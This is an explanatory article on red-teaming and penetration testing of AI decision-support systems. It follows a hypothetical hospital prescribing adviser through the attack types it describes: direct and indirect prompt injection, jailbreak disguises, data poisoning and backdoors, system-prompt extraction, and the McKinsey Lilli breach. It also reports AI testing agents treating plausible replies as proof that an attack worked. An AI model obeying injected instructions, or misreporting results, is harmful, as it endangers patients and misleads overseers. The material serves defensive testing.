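# Penetration testing and red-teaming of AI decision-support systems before deployment, and how exposure grows with user numbers

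## AI decision-support systems and the attacks on them

An AI decision-support system is software that uses a trained model to advise a human decision-maker. Medical systems warn of drug interactions, rank treatments or propose a single one. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the example of software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Military systems turn satellite imagery, sensor readings, social media feeds and mobile phone signals into analyses and recommendations for commanders, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

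Because people act on these systems' advice, some organisations attack them before releasing them. A penetration test is an authorised, time-limited attempt to find and exploit flaws in a named target, while red-teaming imitates an adversary who pursues a goal against the system and the people who run it. Both exercises have to start with an account of what can be attacked, which includes much more than the model. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) criticise current practice for concentrating on flaws in individual models and neglecting interactions between models, users and their surroundings.

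### A prescribing adviser and its layers

Suppose a hospital group builds a prescribing adviser. A clinician types a question about a patient, and the software suggests a drug and a dose, with reasons. Two hundred clinicians pilot it for 90 days, each sending 20 queries a day. The group then offers it to 50,000 clinicians. The figures below assume that all of them use it every day at the pilot's rate. A user-day is one person using the system for one day.

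| | Pilot | General release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinicians | 200 | 50,000 |
| Queries per day | 4,000 | 1,000,000 |
| User-days in 90 days | 18,000 | 4,500,000 |
| Queries in 90 days | 360,000 | 90,000,000 |

On its first full day of general release the adviser would handle more queries than in the whole pilot.

The adviser's bottom layer is data from the patient's record (diagnoses, laboratory results, current medicines, letters from other hospitals) and from reference material such as treatment guidelines and the hospital's list of approved drugs. For each question, the software looks up the relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation.

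The layer above the data is the model, here a large language model. The hospital group probably did not train it from scratch. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that most developers cannot afford to, and that privacy rules often push hospitals towards models they can run on their own machines. Many therefore adapt an openly available model, and inherit anything put into it by its makers or by anyone who tampered with it along the way.

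The application is the software around the model. It holds the system prompt, a standing set of instructions such as "recommend only drugs on the approved list". It combines those instructions, the retrieved passages and the clinician's question into one text, sends that text to the model, and displays the answer. It may also have permission to take actions, such as preparing a prescription for signature.

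AI decision-support systems rely on ordinary logins, browsers, databases, networks and servers. Tjoa, Buttinger and colleagues proposed an early scheme for penetration-testing AI systems, in which they call this layer the platform. Their scheme uses standard security testing for the platform and extra methods for the AI components.

The last layer is the clinician, who reads the suggestion and prescribes, or doesn't.

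A system's attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can try to enter it, affect it or take data out of it. *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a National Academies chapter on US Air Force systems, starts with the conventional attack surface and, for an AI system, adds the model's supply chain, its training data and the surroundings that the system's sensors observe.

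### Ways to attack the adviser

**Conventional intrusion** requires no knowledge of AI. Suppose an attacker gets into an unpatched database server and deletes a harmless hay fever tablet from the list of approved drugs. The adviser stops suggesting the tablet, even though the model is working as designed. The National Academies committee judged that traditional threats frequently outweigh those peculiar to AI. This is expert judgement, not a count of incidents, but it is a useful corrective because much of the research literature leaves out conventional intrusion. For example, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, explicitly leaves it to other taxonomies.

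An attacker with a **stolen account** doesn't need a software flaw. For example, the attacker could trick a nurse into typing her password on a fake login page, sign in as her, and read the AI system's suggestions for her ward. The server would register this as the nurse's own activity. Goh and colleagues recommend checking each user's identity and rate of requests before any query reaches the model. A rate limit will catch an intruder who sends thousands of queries, but not one who sends the nurse's usual 20.

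**Prompt injection** is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It works because the application combines the hospital's instructions, the patient's letters and the user's question into one stream of text, and nothing in the stream reliably marks which parts are instructions and which are material to read. Vassilev and colleagues compare this with SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

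In a direct injection, the user types the injected text. A user of the adviser might tell it to ignore the approved list and recommend a particular brand of vitamin C for every patient. Crude requests such as this often fail, so attackers disguise them as role-play, encode them, or translate them into a language that the model's safety training barely covered. On an internal hospital tool, the direct attacker is either a staff member or someone using a stolen account, so the main worry is that a user will get the model to reveal or do more than their permissions allow.

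In an indirect injection, a third party hides the instruction in material the model will read. Suppose the vitamin seller writes the sentence into a referral letter. When a clinician later asks about the patient, the application retrieves the letter and recommends vitamin C, although the clinician has done nothing unusual. The seller does not need an account at the hospital, only a way to get a document into a record. Someone who reads the letter may not notice the instruction. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (2025) lists zero-width characters, metadata and images among the places where instructions can be hidden.

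**Poisoning** corrupts a system's training data or the sources it looks things up in. For example, if someone fills the web with articles praising an imaginary herbal tea for coughs, and a developer includes them in the training text, the system may recommend the tea. Goh and colleagues cite an experiment by Alber and colleagues in which medical misinformation in only 0.001% of the training tokens (word fragments) made a model more likely to produce harmful medical text. Models trained on poisoned data still scored about the same on standard benchmarks. An attacker can also plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a chosen trigger phrase. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic found that such backdoors can survive the usual forms of safety training.

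An attacker can poison a model's reference data without access to its training. Vassilev and colleagues describe a method called Phantom, in which one crafted document in the collection that a model searches is enough to steer its answers. They classify this as indirect prompt injection, which overlaps with data poisoning because a single document can contain both a false guideline that misinforms the model and a hidden instruction for it to follow.

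**Altered inputs** contain small changes that an attacker has made to push the model into an error. They carry no instruction and no false claim that a person would notice. If the adviser reads scanned medicine lists, a few specks on the scan might make it read "vitamin C" as "vitamin D". The standard demonstration is a stop sign that an image classifier took for a speed limit sign. In text, an attacker can swap Latin letters for Cyrillic ones that look the same, so that a safety filter no longer recognises a forbidden word. An attacker may be able to fool a military system without touching a computer, by using camouflage to change what its sensors detect.

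**Extraction of private data** takes information out of the system. For example, a user asks the adviser to repeat everything it received before the question, and the answer includes the hospital's hidden instructions and a line from a letter that the user had no right to see. Vassilev and colleagues report that a small set of fixed queries recovered more than 60% of system prompts for some combinations of model and dataset. When asked, a model can also repeat word for word the database rows that an application gave it only to summarize. Training data can leak too, including email addresses and phone numbers.

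An attacker can chain these methods, for example by using a stolen account to add a poisoned guideline to the reference library. Its effects then reach every clinician in the hospital group.

### Changing the advice

Most attacks on computer systems aim to steal something, break something or take control. An attacker can target a decision-support system less conspicuously by slightly changing its advice and relying on a trusting user to follow it. In a medical system, for example, the attacker doesn't need permission to prescribe, because the clinician who follows the advice already has it.

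*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) describes attacks that add a single malicious line to a medical assistant's instructions. One line tells the model to include ibuprofen and warfarin, a combination that raises the risk of bleeding, in its drug list regardless of the case. Another tells it to add five kinds of scan to every list of recommended tests. A doctor might well question the drugs, but the scans would look like caution, and their cost would only become apparent later.

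Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, measured how often prompt injection led models to recommend unsafe treatments. They wrote 12 clinical scenarios as six-turn conversations between a patient and a model, and ran each three times on three small commercial models, with and without an injection at the third turn. Some injections used details of the patient's case to make a poor treatment sound reasonable; others supplied fabricated studies and guidelines. At the fourth turn, the models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 attacked conversations and 4 of the 108 controls. In 75 of the attacked conversations, the recommendation persisted at the sixth turn, after the patient had asked about safety.

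The team then tried its most dangerous scenario, thalidomide for a pregnant patient, on three flagship models of October 2025. Simulated malicious code in the browser added hidden text to the patient's first message. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended the drug in all five runs, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in four of five.

These numbers should be read with caution because the patients were simulated, five runs per model is a very small sample, and the browser attack works only if the user's machine is already compromised. Later models may behave differently. Most importantly, no clinician reviewed the model's advice before it reached the patient, and almost any doctor would reject thalidomide in pregnancy. But the milder manipulations worked at least as well. All 27 attacked conversations in the moderate-harm scenarios, such as red ginseng for high blood pressure, ended in the attacker's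 recommendation. Lee and colleagues add that such advice is hard to tell from a model's normal output, and conclude that defenders should block the injection and not rely on filtering recommendations afterwards.

Much depends on the clinician, and clinicians are prone to automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions. The FDA guidance distinguishes errors of commission, where a clinician follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, where a clinician fails to act because no prompt appeared. An attacker can try to cause either, but suppressing a warning may be safer for the attacker because the clinician sees nothing to question. Time pressure makes the bias worse, in hospitals and in war. The ICRC warns of a commander acting as a "human rubber stamp" by launching an attack based solely on a system's output.

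The clearest experimental estimate of how wrong advice affects users comes from a radiology study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026). In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms beside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The study used no real AI system, so these figures don't transfer directly to practice. But a patient attacker would choose the same sequence, giving good advice until people stopped checking it and then giving bad advice.

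*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026), a randomised trial in real clinics, tested whether physicians' notes showed the chatbot's influence. A classifier was barely better than chance at distinguishing notes by doctors who had used the chatbot from notes by doctors who had not, which is evidence against wholesale copying. But nobody was attacking the chatbot, and notes can also look alike because the doctor and the software agreed. The trial therefore doesn't show how many doctors would have caught a deliberately wrong suggestion.

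The most common safeguard is human approval. Goh and colleagues want a clinician to approve every high-impact action, such as a discharge assistant's update to a patient's medication list. This stops a hijacked model from acting alone, but it does much less against an attack designed to get the clinician's approval.

### Vulnerability, threat, exposure, resilience and risk

Security specialists and machine-learning researchers often use the same words differently. "Exposure", for one, is also the name of a measure of how strongly a model has memorised a piece of its training data, which is not the sense here. Applied to the prescribing adviser, the basic terms are these:

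- A **vulnerability** is a flaw that lets an attacker do something the owner did not allow, such as the adviser's tendency to obey instructions hidden in a referral letter.
- A **threat** is a possible source of harm, such as the vitamin seller who wants his brand on every prescription and knows how to get letters into patients' records.
- **Exposure** is how much opportunity for attack the system meets in use over a given period, which for this attack depends on how many outside letters the adviser reads in, say, a month.
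- **Resilience** is the ability to resist attack, notice it, keep working safely, recover and adapt, and the hospital shows it if the pharmacy spots the run of vitamin prescriptions, clinicians prescribe safely without the adviser, and engineers remove the letters and close the route.
- **Risk** combines how far a possible event threatens the system with how bad the outcome would be, so a hidden instruction that adds vitamin C poses less risk than an equally likely one that doubles a dose of warfarin.

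When the number of clinicians using the adviser grows from 200 to 50,000, the number of letters it reads may grow 250-fold, but the flaw in how it handles them doesn't change.

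## Penetration testing and red-teaming compared

Penetration testing and red-teaming are both authorised attacks, but penetration testers look for as many serious flaws as they can, while a red team pursues a goal set by the owner. For a penetration test, the hospital group might give two testers a fortnight to find and use as many serious flaws in the prescribing adviser as they can. For a red-team exercise, it might ask a team to get vitamin C onto 100 prescriptions for made-up patients by any method the team chooses. The team could hide an instruction in a letter, or phone the helpdesk, pretend to be a doctor and ask for a new password. Red teams often work without warning the security staff, to find out whether they notice.

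A penetration test therefore produces a list of flaws in one target, while a red-team exercise produces an account of a few attacks and how the defenders responded. The table compares several other kinds of checking that sound similar, with invented results for the adviser.

| Activity | What happens | Possible result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerability scan | Software checks the system against a list of known flaws | The database server lacks a security update |
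| Penetration test | Testers find and exploit flaws in a named target within a set time | Testers used the server to delete a drug from the approved list |
| Red-team exercise | A team imitates an adversary with a goal | A stolen password and a false guideline put vitamin C on 100 test prescriptions, and nobody noticed for nine days |
| Benchmark test | The model answers a fixed set of questions with known answers | It gets 94% of pharmacology questions right |
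| Safety evaluation | Evaluators check whether the system can cause harm, with or without an attacker | It suggests adult doses for small children |
| Bug bounty | The owner pays outsiders who report flaws | A student reports a page that opens without a login |

A scan and a penetration test may find the same flaw but produce different evidence. Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Raouf (2026), in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, point out that a scanner's finding is only a possible weakness. Penetration testers have to show that an attacker could use it, under stated conditions, to do damage that matters.

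Benchmarks involve no attacker, so a good score doesn't rule out a serious vulnerability, as the poisoned medical models showed. A safety evaluation overlaps with red-teaming when the evaluators play attackers, but it also covers harm that nobody intends. A bug bounty has no fixed team, and the owner learns only about flaws that outsiders chose to look for.

### Different uses of the terms

The "red" in red-teaming comes from war games. Majumdar and colleagues trace it to Kriegsspiel, a war game adopted by the Prussian army in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. The US National Security Agency brought red teams into computer security in the 1980s to assess classified systems.

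In AI, red-teaming often means only typing prompts into a language model and noting any harmful or incorrect outputs. Developers can automate this. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which one model writes attacks, the target model answers them, and another model judges the answers. *AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026) used this method to run 25 test conversations against nine recent language models and found all nine vulnerable to varying degrees. The judging model was right 92% of the time. Such a test quickly produces comparable figures, but it doesn't cover the databases, logins and people around a model.

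Official definitions differ too. *AI Red Teaming*, a post by Spring and Bawa for the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines red-teaming as third-party safety and security evaluation of AI systems. This definition could include a benchmark test but excludes a developer's own red team. The guide from Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, has separate steps for red-teaming with individual prompts and for red-teaming an entire system. A hospital that buys a "red-teamed" product should therefore ask what the team attacked.

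The word "penetration" causes another difficulty because it suggests a break-in, and the vitamin seller who hides an instruction in a referral letter doesn't break into anything. Allahbakhsh and colleagues therefore propose a wider definition, under which testers have penetrated an AI system if they make it behave in a way that defeats its purpose, using only the access a realistic attacker would have. This definition includes the vitamin letter but excludes an overdose that the adviser suggests without any interference, because no attacker caused it.

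They also distinguish degrees of success. If the letter changes the recommended drug repeatedly, the testers have confirmed a penetration. If the letter works only when a hospital has switched on a certain setting, the penetration is conditional. If the adviser mentions vitamin C but still recommends the right drug, it is susceptible but has not been penetrated. If every attack fails, the testers have learned only that those attacks failed under those conditions. This is one group's proposal, not an accepted standard, but it lets testers report an attack on advice without exaggerating it.

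### The steps of a test

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, has published a method for testing generative AI from start to finish. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), released on 20 October, divides the work into eight phases. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described each phase when the draft came out in July. Applied to the prescribing adviser, with invented findings, they would go roughly as follows:

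1. **Planning.** The hospital group authorises the test in writing and agrees its rules of engagement, which set out what the testers may do. The two sides also choose goals. "The adviser should be safe" is too vague to test, so they settle on "an outsider must not be able to change which drug the adviser recommends". The testers get a copy of the system filled with made-up patients.

2. **Reconnaissance.** The testers collect information about the adviser's design and defences. NeuralTrust's example is working out which family a model belongs to from the way it refuses unsafe requests. Here the testers discover that the adviser runs on an openly available model, so they can practise on their own copy.

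3. **Attack surface mapping.** They chart every point where someone could reach or influence the adviser, and then model the threats by noting who could reach each one. The vitamin seller can get a letter into a patient's record but can't reach the database. A nurse's stolen account can reach the adviser but not the guideline library. This gives the testers a list of possible entry points and a plan for trying them.

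4. **Exploitation.** The testers try the attacks. One gets into the unpatched server. Another finds that a letter with a hidden instruction changes the recommended drug in 14 of 50 attempts. She repeats the attack because a model can respond differently to the same input, which is why Lempinen and colleagues consider a single run insufficient.

5. **Persistence.** They find out whether an attack outlasts one session and whether it can lead to greater access. An instruction typed into the chat disappears when the clinician closes it. The letter stays in the record and can affect every clinician who asks about that patient. The testers also discover that it can make the adviser prepare a prescription for signature.

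6. **Impact assessment.** The testers work out how much harm each attack could do. The letter affects one patient, whereas a false guideline affects everyone with the condition it covers. They show the altered advice to several clinicians, who reject a dangerous dose but accept the vitamin C.

7. **Reporting.** The report describes the attacker's access, the attack, the 14 successes in 50 attempts, the version of the model, the likely harm and a suggested repair. The managers get a short account of the risk, while the engineers get enough detail to reproduce it.

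8. **Remediation.** Engineers update the server, restrict what the adviser can do with outside letters, and add an alert for suspicious instructions. The testers then repeat their attacks. The server attack no longer works, and the letter now succeeds once in 50 attempts. They also check that the repair hasn't caused a new problem, such as the adviser ignoring a genuine allergy warning in a letter. The engineers keep the successful attacks as automatic tests for future versions.

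The server update eliminated one attack, while the new restrictions only made another less frequent. This difference is part of a dispute about who should test AI systems and how.

### Whole systems or model behaviour

Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that AI red-teaming should become a branch of cyber red-teaming, the older practice of imitating attacks on computer systems. Attackers will use whichever weakness is easiest to exploit, whether it lies in a model or in a login page, so a team that tests only the model or only the login page is not imitating a realistic attacker.

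They support this with an earlier review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on cyber red-teaming. None of the cyber papers reported an attack on an AI component. All of the AI papers did, but none reported agreeing terms with the owner beforehand, scanning for weaknesses or exploiting a conventional flaw. The review covers published papers, and much commercial testing is confidential, so working teams may test more than these counts show. Still, the counts suggest that AI and cyber red-teaming researchers have been studying different parts of the same systems.

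Spring and Bawa go further and place AI red-teaming within ordinary software testing, which is more than four decades old. They argue that AI is not unique in endangering people, since software flaws in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, led to several deaths in 1986. They also argue that randomness does not set AI apart. The Therac-25's flaw was a race condition, an error that appears only when operations happen in the wrong order, and such errors are often hard to reproduce.

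Opponents of this view think that AI and conventional software are fundamentally different. According to Sinha and colleagues, these opponents want separate centres for reporting AI vulnerabilities and separate bug bounties, and they fear that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Their position has some merit, because a conventional tester looks for stolen data, a crashed service or control of a machine, and may find none of these after an attack that changed only the adviser's recommendation.

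Randomness also matters more than Spring and Bawa allow. A race condition is hard to find, but a programmer who finds one can usually remove it. Engineers can rarely remove a model's tendency to follow injected text, so they need to know how often an attack works before and after a repair. Sinha and colleagues accept much of this. They note that researchers have spent over a decade studying altered images that fool classifiers, with little progress on a fix. They reply that conventional computing also has permanent flaws, such as Spectre, a class of vulnerabilities in modern processors, and that the industry copes by adding other layers of defence.

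The opponents' case is strongest on social harms. Cyber red teams mainly consider harm to the organisation that owns a system, but AI can also harm its users, for example by worsening their mental health. Majumdar and colleagues report that most AI testing is in English and that few red-teamers know much about linguistics, law or ethics. A security specialist might never discover that the adviser gives worse recommendations when a patient's letters are in Polish. Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to include people from other fields and to start before anyone builds the system, by asking whether the problem needs AI.

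The argument for testing whole systems is convincing, because every real attack on the adviser has to pass through its other layers or its users. The opponents are right that testing needs repeated trials and specialists in model behaviour. A single team can test the whole system and meet those needs, so the remaining disagreement is largely about institutions. Harms without an attacker, such as the worse advice for Polish-speaking patients, belong in a safety evaluation, and a hospital shouldn't assume a security test has covered them.

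### A covert test in a hospital

An early test of both a system and its users predates current language models. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) investigated whether an attacker could alter a patient's CT scan before a radiologist saw it. They carried out a covert penetration test on a hospital's radiology department, with the hospital's full permission.

The testers waited one night until cleaning staff opened the doors, found the scanner room, and connected a small computer between the scanner's workstation and the network that stores the images. Installing it took 30 seconds. They hid it under a floor panel and could then control it wirelessly from the waiting room, about 20 metres away. To avoid using a patient, they scanned a medical dummy and intercepted its images. The hospital's network sent the scan twice, and both copies were readable, although one was supposed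 to travel over an encrypted connection. Within ten minutes, the device had picked up the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff.

The team reported the weaknesses to the hospital and its software supplier, and learned that hospitals commonly left such traffic unencrypted, partly because old equipment didn't support encryption and partly because staff thought a network without a direct internet connection didn't need it.

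In a separate experiment, radiologists missed most of the changes to scans, which makes access to the images more serious. The researchers trained an AI system to add or remove signs of lung cancer, and gave three radiologists 70 altered and 30 genuine scans. The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients with added tumours and declared 94% of those with removed tumours healthy. After learning about the attack, they still misdiagnosed 60% of the first group and 87% of the second. A leading AI model for lung cancer screening misdiagnosed every altered scan.

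Three radiologists are too few for the exact percentages to be reliable, and none of them was treating a real patient with other test results to consider. Still, the hospital test showed that an attacker could reach the scans, and the experiment showed that neither the radiologists nor the screening software could be relied on to detect the tampering. Testing only the screening model would not have revealed the unlocked room or the unencrypted network.

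Since then, forging medical images has become much easier. Mirsky's team had to build and train its own system, whereas anyone can now ask a chatbot for an X-ray. RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) describes a study in which 17 radiologists from six countries viewed genuine X-rays and ones made with ChatGPT. Only 41% noticed AI-generated images when they didn't know the study's purpose. Once they knew that some were fake, they classified 75% of the images correctly on average. Four general-purpose AI models scored between 57% and 85%. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2019, because the earlier study used altered three-dimensional scans and this one used entirely generated flat images.

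Progress in network security is less obvious. Internet scans have continued to find thousands of medical image servers that use no encryption and accept connections without a login.

### The attack on McKinsey's Lilli

Lilli, an internal AI platform at the consulting firm McKinsey, answers consultants' questions and searches more than 100,000 internal documents, so it supports decisions about clients' businesses. In 2026 an AI agent, a program in which a model plans and carries out a task in many steps, found a way into Lilli's database. The fullest account is *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* by CodeWall, the start-up that built the agent and sells this kind of testing.

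On 28 February, CodeWall's agent started with no password and no inside knowledge. It found public documentation for more than 200 of the connection points that other software uses to communicate with Lilli. Twenty-two of them required no login, and one handled part of each incoming request unsafely, which allowed SQL injection. Within two hours, the agent could read and change the entire production database, which staff were using. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told the technology news site The Stack that the model usage cost $20.

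CodeWall lists what was within reach:

- 46.5 million chat messages
- 728,000 files
- 57,000 user accounts
- 3.68 million passages from the documents that Lilli searches
- 95 model configurations, including the system prompts that told Lilli how to answer

CodeWall says an attacker could have rewritten the system prompts with a single command. If someone had added an instruction to make every takeover look slightly cheaper than it was, consultants would have received the altered advice from their usual tool, with no new software or visible fault to make them suspicious. CodeWall also says a changed prompt leaves no trace in the logs, but that depends on the system, since an owner can set a database to record every change.

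CodeWall informed McKinsey on 1 March. McKinsey closed the unprotected connection points the next day, and CodeWall published its account on 9 March. McKinsey told The Stack that it had fixed the problem within hours of confirming it. The company also said an investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or confidential client information.

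The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because CodeWall's large figures count what its agent could have read, and the company says it accessed only what it needed to confirm the flaws. It does report retrieving live data, including employees' search histories. It is unclear from the public statements whether any of this data concerned clients. Price says McKinsey's team checked and amended CodeWall's article before publication, which makes serious errors less likely, but the figures come from a company advertising its product.

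This was a penetration test only if McKinsey authorised it. McKinsey had not hired CodeWall or agreed a scope with it. Price argues that McKinsey's public policy on reporting vulnerabilities explicitly authorised the work, provided that researchers followed its rules. The exercise was closer to an unpaid bug bounty, because an outsider chose the target under a standing policy and reported what it found. The AI suggested McKinsey after Price asked it for prominent organisations with such policies.

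Testing only the model would have missed the unprotected connection to Lilli's database, even if testers had sent thousands of manipulative prompts. If Lilli had refused every improper request, they might have called it secure, although an intruder could have used that connection to replace the instructions that made it refuse. The equivalent for the prescribing adviser would be testing whether it keeps to the approved drug list while anyone could change the list or the instruction to follow it.

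A purely conventional test could also miss part of the risk. The security director Rajat Rai told The Stack that the core flaws were classic ones, not specific to AI, but that the writable prompts created a danger beyond data theft. A tester who reported only "database access" would have understated an attacker's ability to alter the system's advice.

Conventional testing doesn't guarantee finding the flaw either. Price says that McKinsey's own tools and outside penetration testers missed it for more than two years, and that a widely used free scanner missed it too. The Lilli case supports testing whole systems, but it is also a reason not to treat one clean report as proof of security.

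### AI agents as testers

CodeWall published a success, and outsiders don't know how many other targets its agent tried. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) provides a better measure because it compared people and agents on the same live university network of about 8,000 machines. An agent system called ARTEMIS outperformed nine of the ten professionals. It found nine valid vulnerabilities, and 82% of the flaws it reported were genuine. Some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 for a professional. But the agents raised more false alarms than people did and had trouble with graphical interfaces. Six existing agent systems also took part, and most of the professionals did better than agents such as Codex and CyAgent.

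Agents have more difficulty with multi-stage attacks. Markovic (2026), in *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot*, reports on a review of 111 experimental studies from 2025 and 2026. Agents often handled individual stages well but then lost track of which password belonged to which machine, or relied on a route through the network that no longer existed. In one benchmark, only 31% of attempts succeeded from start to finish. Lilli may have suited an agent because the path to its database was short.

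These weaknesses may not last. In another experiment, a system called Incalmo reached its targets in 37 of 40 simulated networks, while the best alternative did so in three. Many of the studies also used older models than those available in December 2026. The 31% is therefore a poor guide for a hospital that wants to know what attackers could do next year.

The reviewers also found that agents sometimes treat a plausible reply as proof that an attack worked. An agent might report deleting a drug from the adviser's approved list when the server had only acknowledged the request. The reviewers therefore want something other than the attacking model to check each result. They also want agents to undo every change they make, and testers to measure whether the agents did so. If an agent left a false guideline in the adviser's library after a test, the adviser could keep using it with real patients.

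Testing firms are adopting AI but keeping people in charge of the attacks. *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey by the industry body CREST of 26 firms that offer threat-led penetration testing. Despite its name, this service is close to red-teaming, because the testers imitate particular attackers and observe how the client responds. Of the firms, 81% used AI beyond experiments, most commonly for assessment and report-writing. None of the 11 regulated firms that answered a question about autonomy let AI carry out tests on its own, but one commercial firm did.

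One reason for caution is that an agent testing a live copy of the prescribing adviser could pass patients' records to the company that runs the agent's model. In the survey, 92% of respondents said that sending client information to an outside AI service required the client's explicit approval.

Human approval also makes the test less realistic. If an agent has to wait an hour for permission before each step, the hospital's security staff have longer to notice the attack than they would with a criminal's agent. CREST's report recommends that testers record such delays and account for them when judging how well the client detected and responded to the attack.

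## Setting the scope of a test

Before a person or an agent attacks the system, the testers and the system's owner agree on a scope: what the testers may attack, by which methods, with what access, for how long, and what counts as success. The scope is usually part of the rules of engagement, which, according to Sinha and colleagues, also cover the threat model, legal terms, and deadlines for reporting, repairing and publishing any flaws. The owner decides what it wants to learn and gives legal protection to testers who act in good faith. The testers contribute their experience and promise to stay within the agreed limits.

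Scope matters most when testers find nothing. If every attack fails, the result covers only the attackers, components and methods that the scope allowed. But if a tester gets the prescribing adviser to recommend vitamin C for a broken leg, the flaw exists whatever the scope left out.

### The attacker and the harm

The threat model describes who might attack, what they want, and what access and resources they have. Sinha and colleagues recommend making it as specific as possible and drawing on reports of real attacks and the system's logs. "A hacker" is too vague for testers to imitate, so the model might instead describe "a vitamin seller who can get letters into patients' records, has no account and can spend $5,000." If testers imitating the seller fail to compromise the system, the hospital still doesn't know what a nurse with a grudge could do from her own account.

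Testers can also waste effort if they define the threat model carelessly. Sinha and colleagues cite criticism of researchers who get chatbots to reveal forbidden information without considering whether a web search would also find it. For example, a team could spend a week tricking the adviser into revealing the usual dose of ibuprofen, even though it is printed on the packet.

The owner then decides which harm counts as a successful attack. Suppose testers send 50 letters containing hidden instructions to recommend vitamin C. The adviser mentions vitamin C in 30 answers and recommends it as the main treatment in 14. Clinicians prescribe it in three cases, and no patient ends up in intensive care. The test has produced 30, 14, three or zero successes, depending on which of these outcomes the owner counts.

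The US Defense Department's 2025 guidebook on cyber operational testing suggests choosing a test's scope by mission effect. The mission is the job people use the system to do. For example, software might recommend routes for trucks carrying water to army bases. Testers could try to break into its database and report what they found. To scope by mission effect, they would instead start with the water arriving late and work backwards to everything that could delay it, including the map data, the radio link and the officer who approves the route. A crash would have little effect if the drivers could manage with paper maps, but moving a bridge on the digital map by two kilometres could make every truck late while the software seemed to work perfectly.

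The equivalent starting point for the prescribing adviser is a patient getting the wrong drug. The test therefore covers the approved list, the referral letters and the clinician, and gives less weight to a break-in that exposes only harmless information, such as the canteen menu.

### Components, access and effort

After choosing the harm, the owner lists the components that testers may attack. Leaving one out is sometimes reasonable, but a clean result then doesn't cover attacks that pass through that component. Testing the components separately doesn't solve this, because parts that are safe individually can be unsafe together, as Sinha and colleagues point out. For example, a program that copies letters accurately and a model that follows instructions well are each harmless, but connecting them lets the vitamin seller instruct the model.

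Testers can have three levels of access:

- With no special access, often called black-box testing, they start with only what an outsider could get.
- With partial access, or grey-box testing, they might have an ordinary account and a description of the design.
- With full access, or white-box testing, they also see the source code, the system prompt, the logs and, where possible, the inner workings of the model.

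A clean result is weakest when it comes from black-box testing, because the testers may have spent the whole fortnight looking for a way in that a patient attacker would find in a month. A clean white-box result is stronger, since most attackers know less than the testers did. But white-box testing doesn't show how hard the attack would be for an outsider, so a hospital that wants both kinds of evidence could start by giving the testers little access and add more later.

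Outsiders can already study the adviser's openly available model, so hiding it from the testers would handicap only the testers. Sinha and colleagues add that developers can't repair a flaw in copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

The owner must also choose between testing a copy and testing the live system. Testers can double a dose of warfarin on a copy filled with made-up patients without hurting anyone. But the copy might run newer software than the live system, and it has no tired doctors and no security staff watching for intruders. A clean result on the copy applies to the live system only as far as the two match, so the testers should record the differences. One compromise is to attack the copy and then run harmless checks on the live system, such as sending a letter about a fictitious patient to see whether the same filter stops it.

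Time and money limit how hard testers can try. If a hidden instruction works once in 100 attempts, a tester who tries it 20 times has an 82% chance of never seeing it work. A scope should therefore give the number of attempts as well as days, particularly because an AI agent can make thousands of attempts in about an hour.

### Prohibitions, consent and stopping

System owners forbid some test methods to prevent accidental damage. A hospital might ban overloading its servers, entering its wards, or phoning the helpdesk to obtain a password. Criminals will ignore these bans, and a clean result doesn't show whether the system would withstand the banned methods. The owner can partly fill this gap by having testers start as if a forbidden step had succeeded. For example, the hospital can create a nurse's account and give testers the password, instead of letting them trick a nurse into revealing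 hers. The test then shows what a criminal could do with a stolen password, but not how easily a nurse would give one away.

The hospital can't give permission on behalf of other organisations. The adviser might depend on a rented server, a commercial drug database and a model run by an outside company, and each supplier has to consent to attacks on its systems. Even typing hostile prompts can cause trouble because, according to Sinha and colleagues, the usage policies of leading AI providers often don't protect good-faith security research. If a supplier refuses, the testers can build an imitation of its service, but a clean result then applies only to the imitation.

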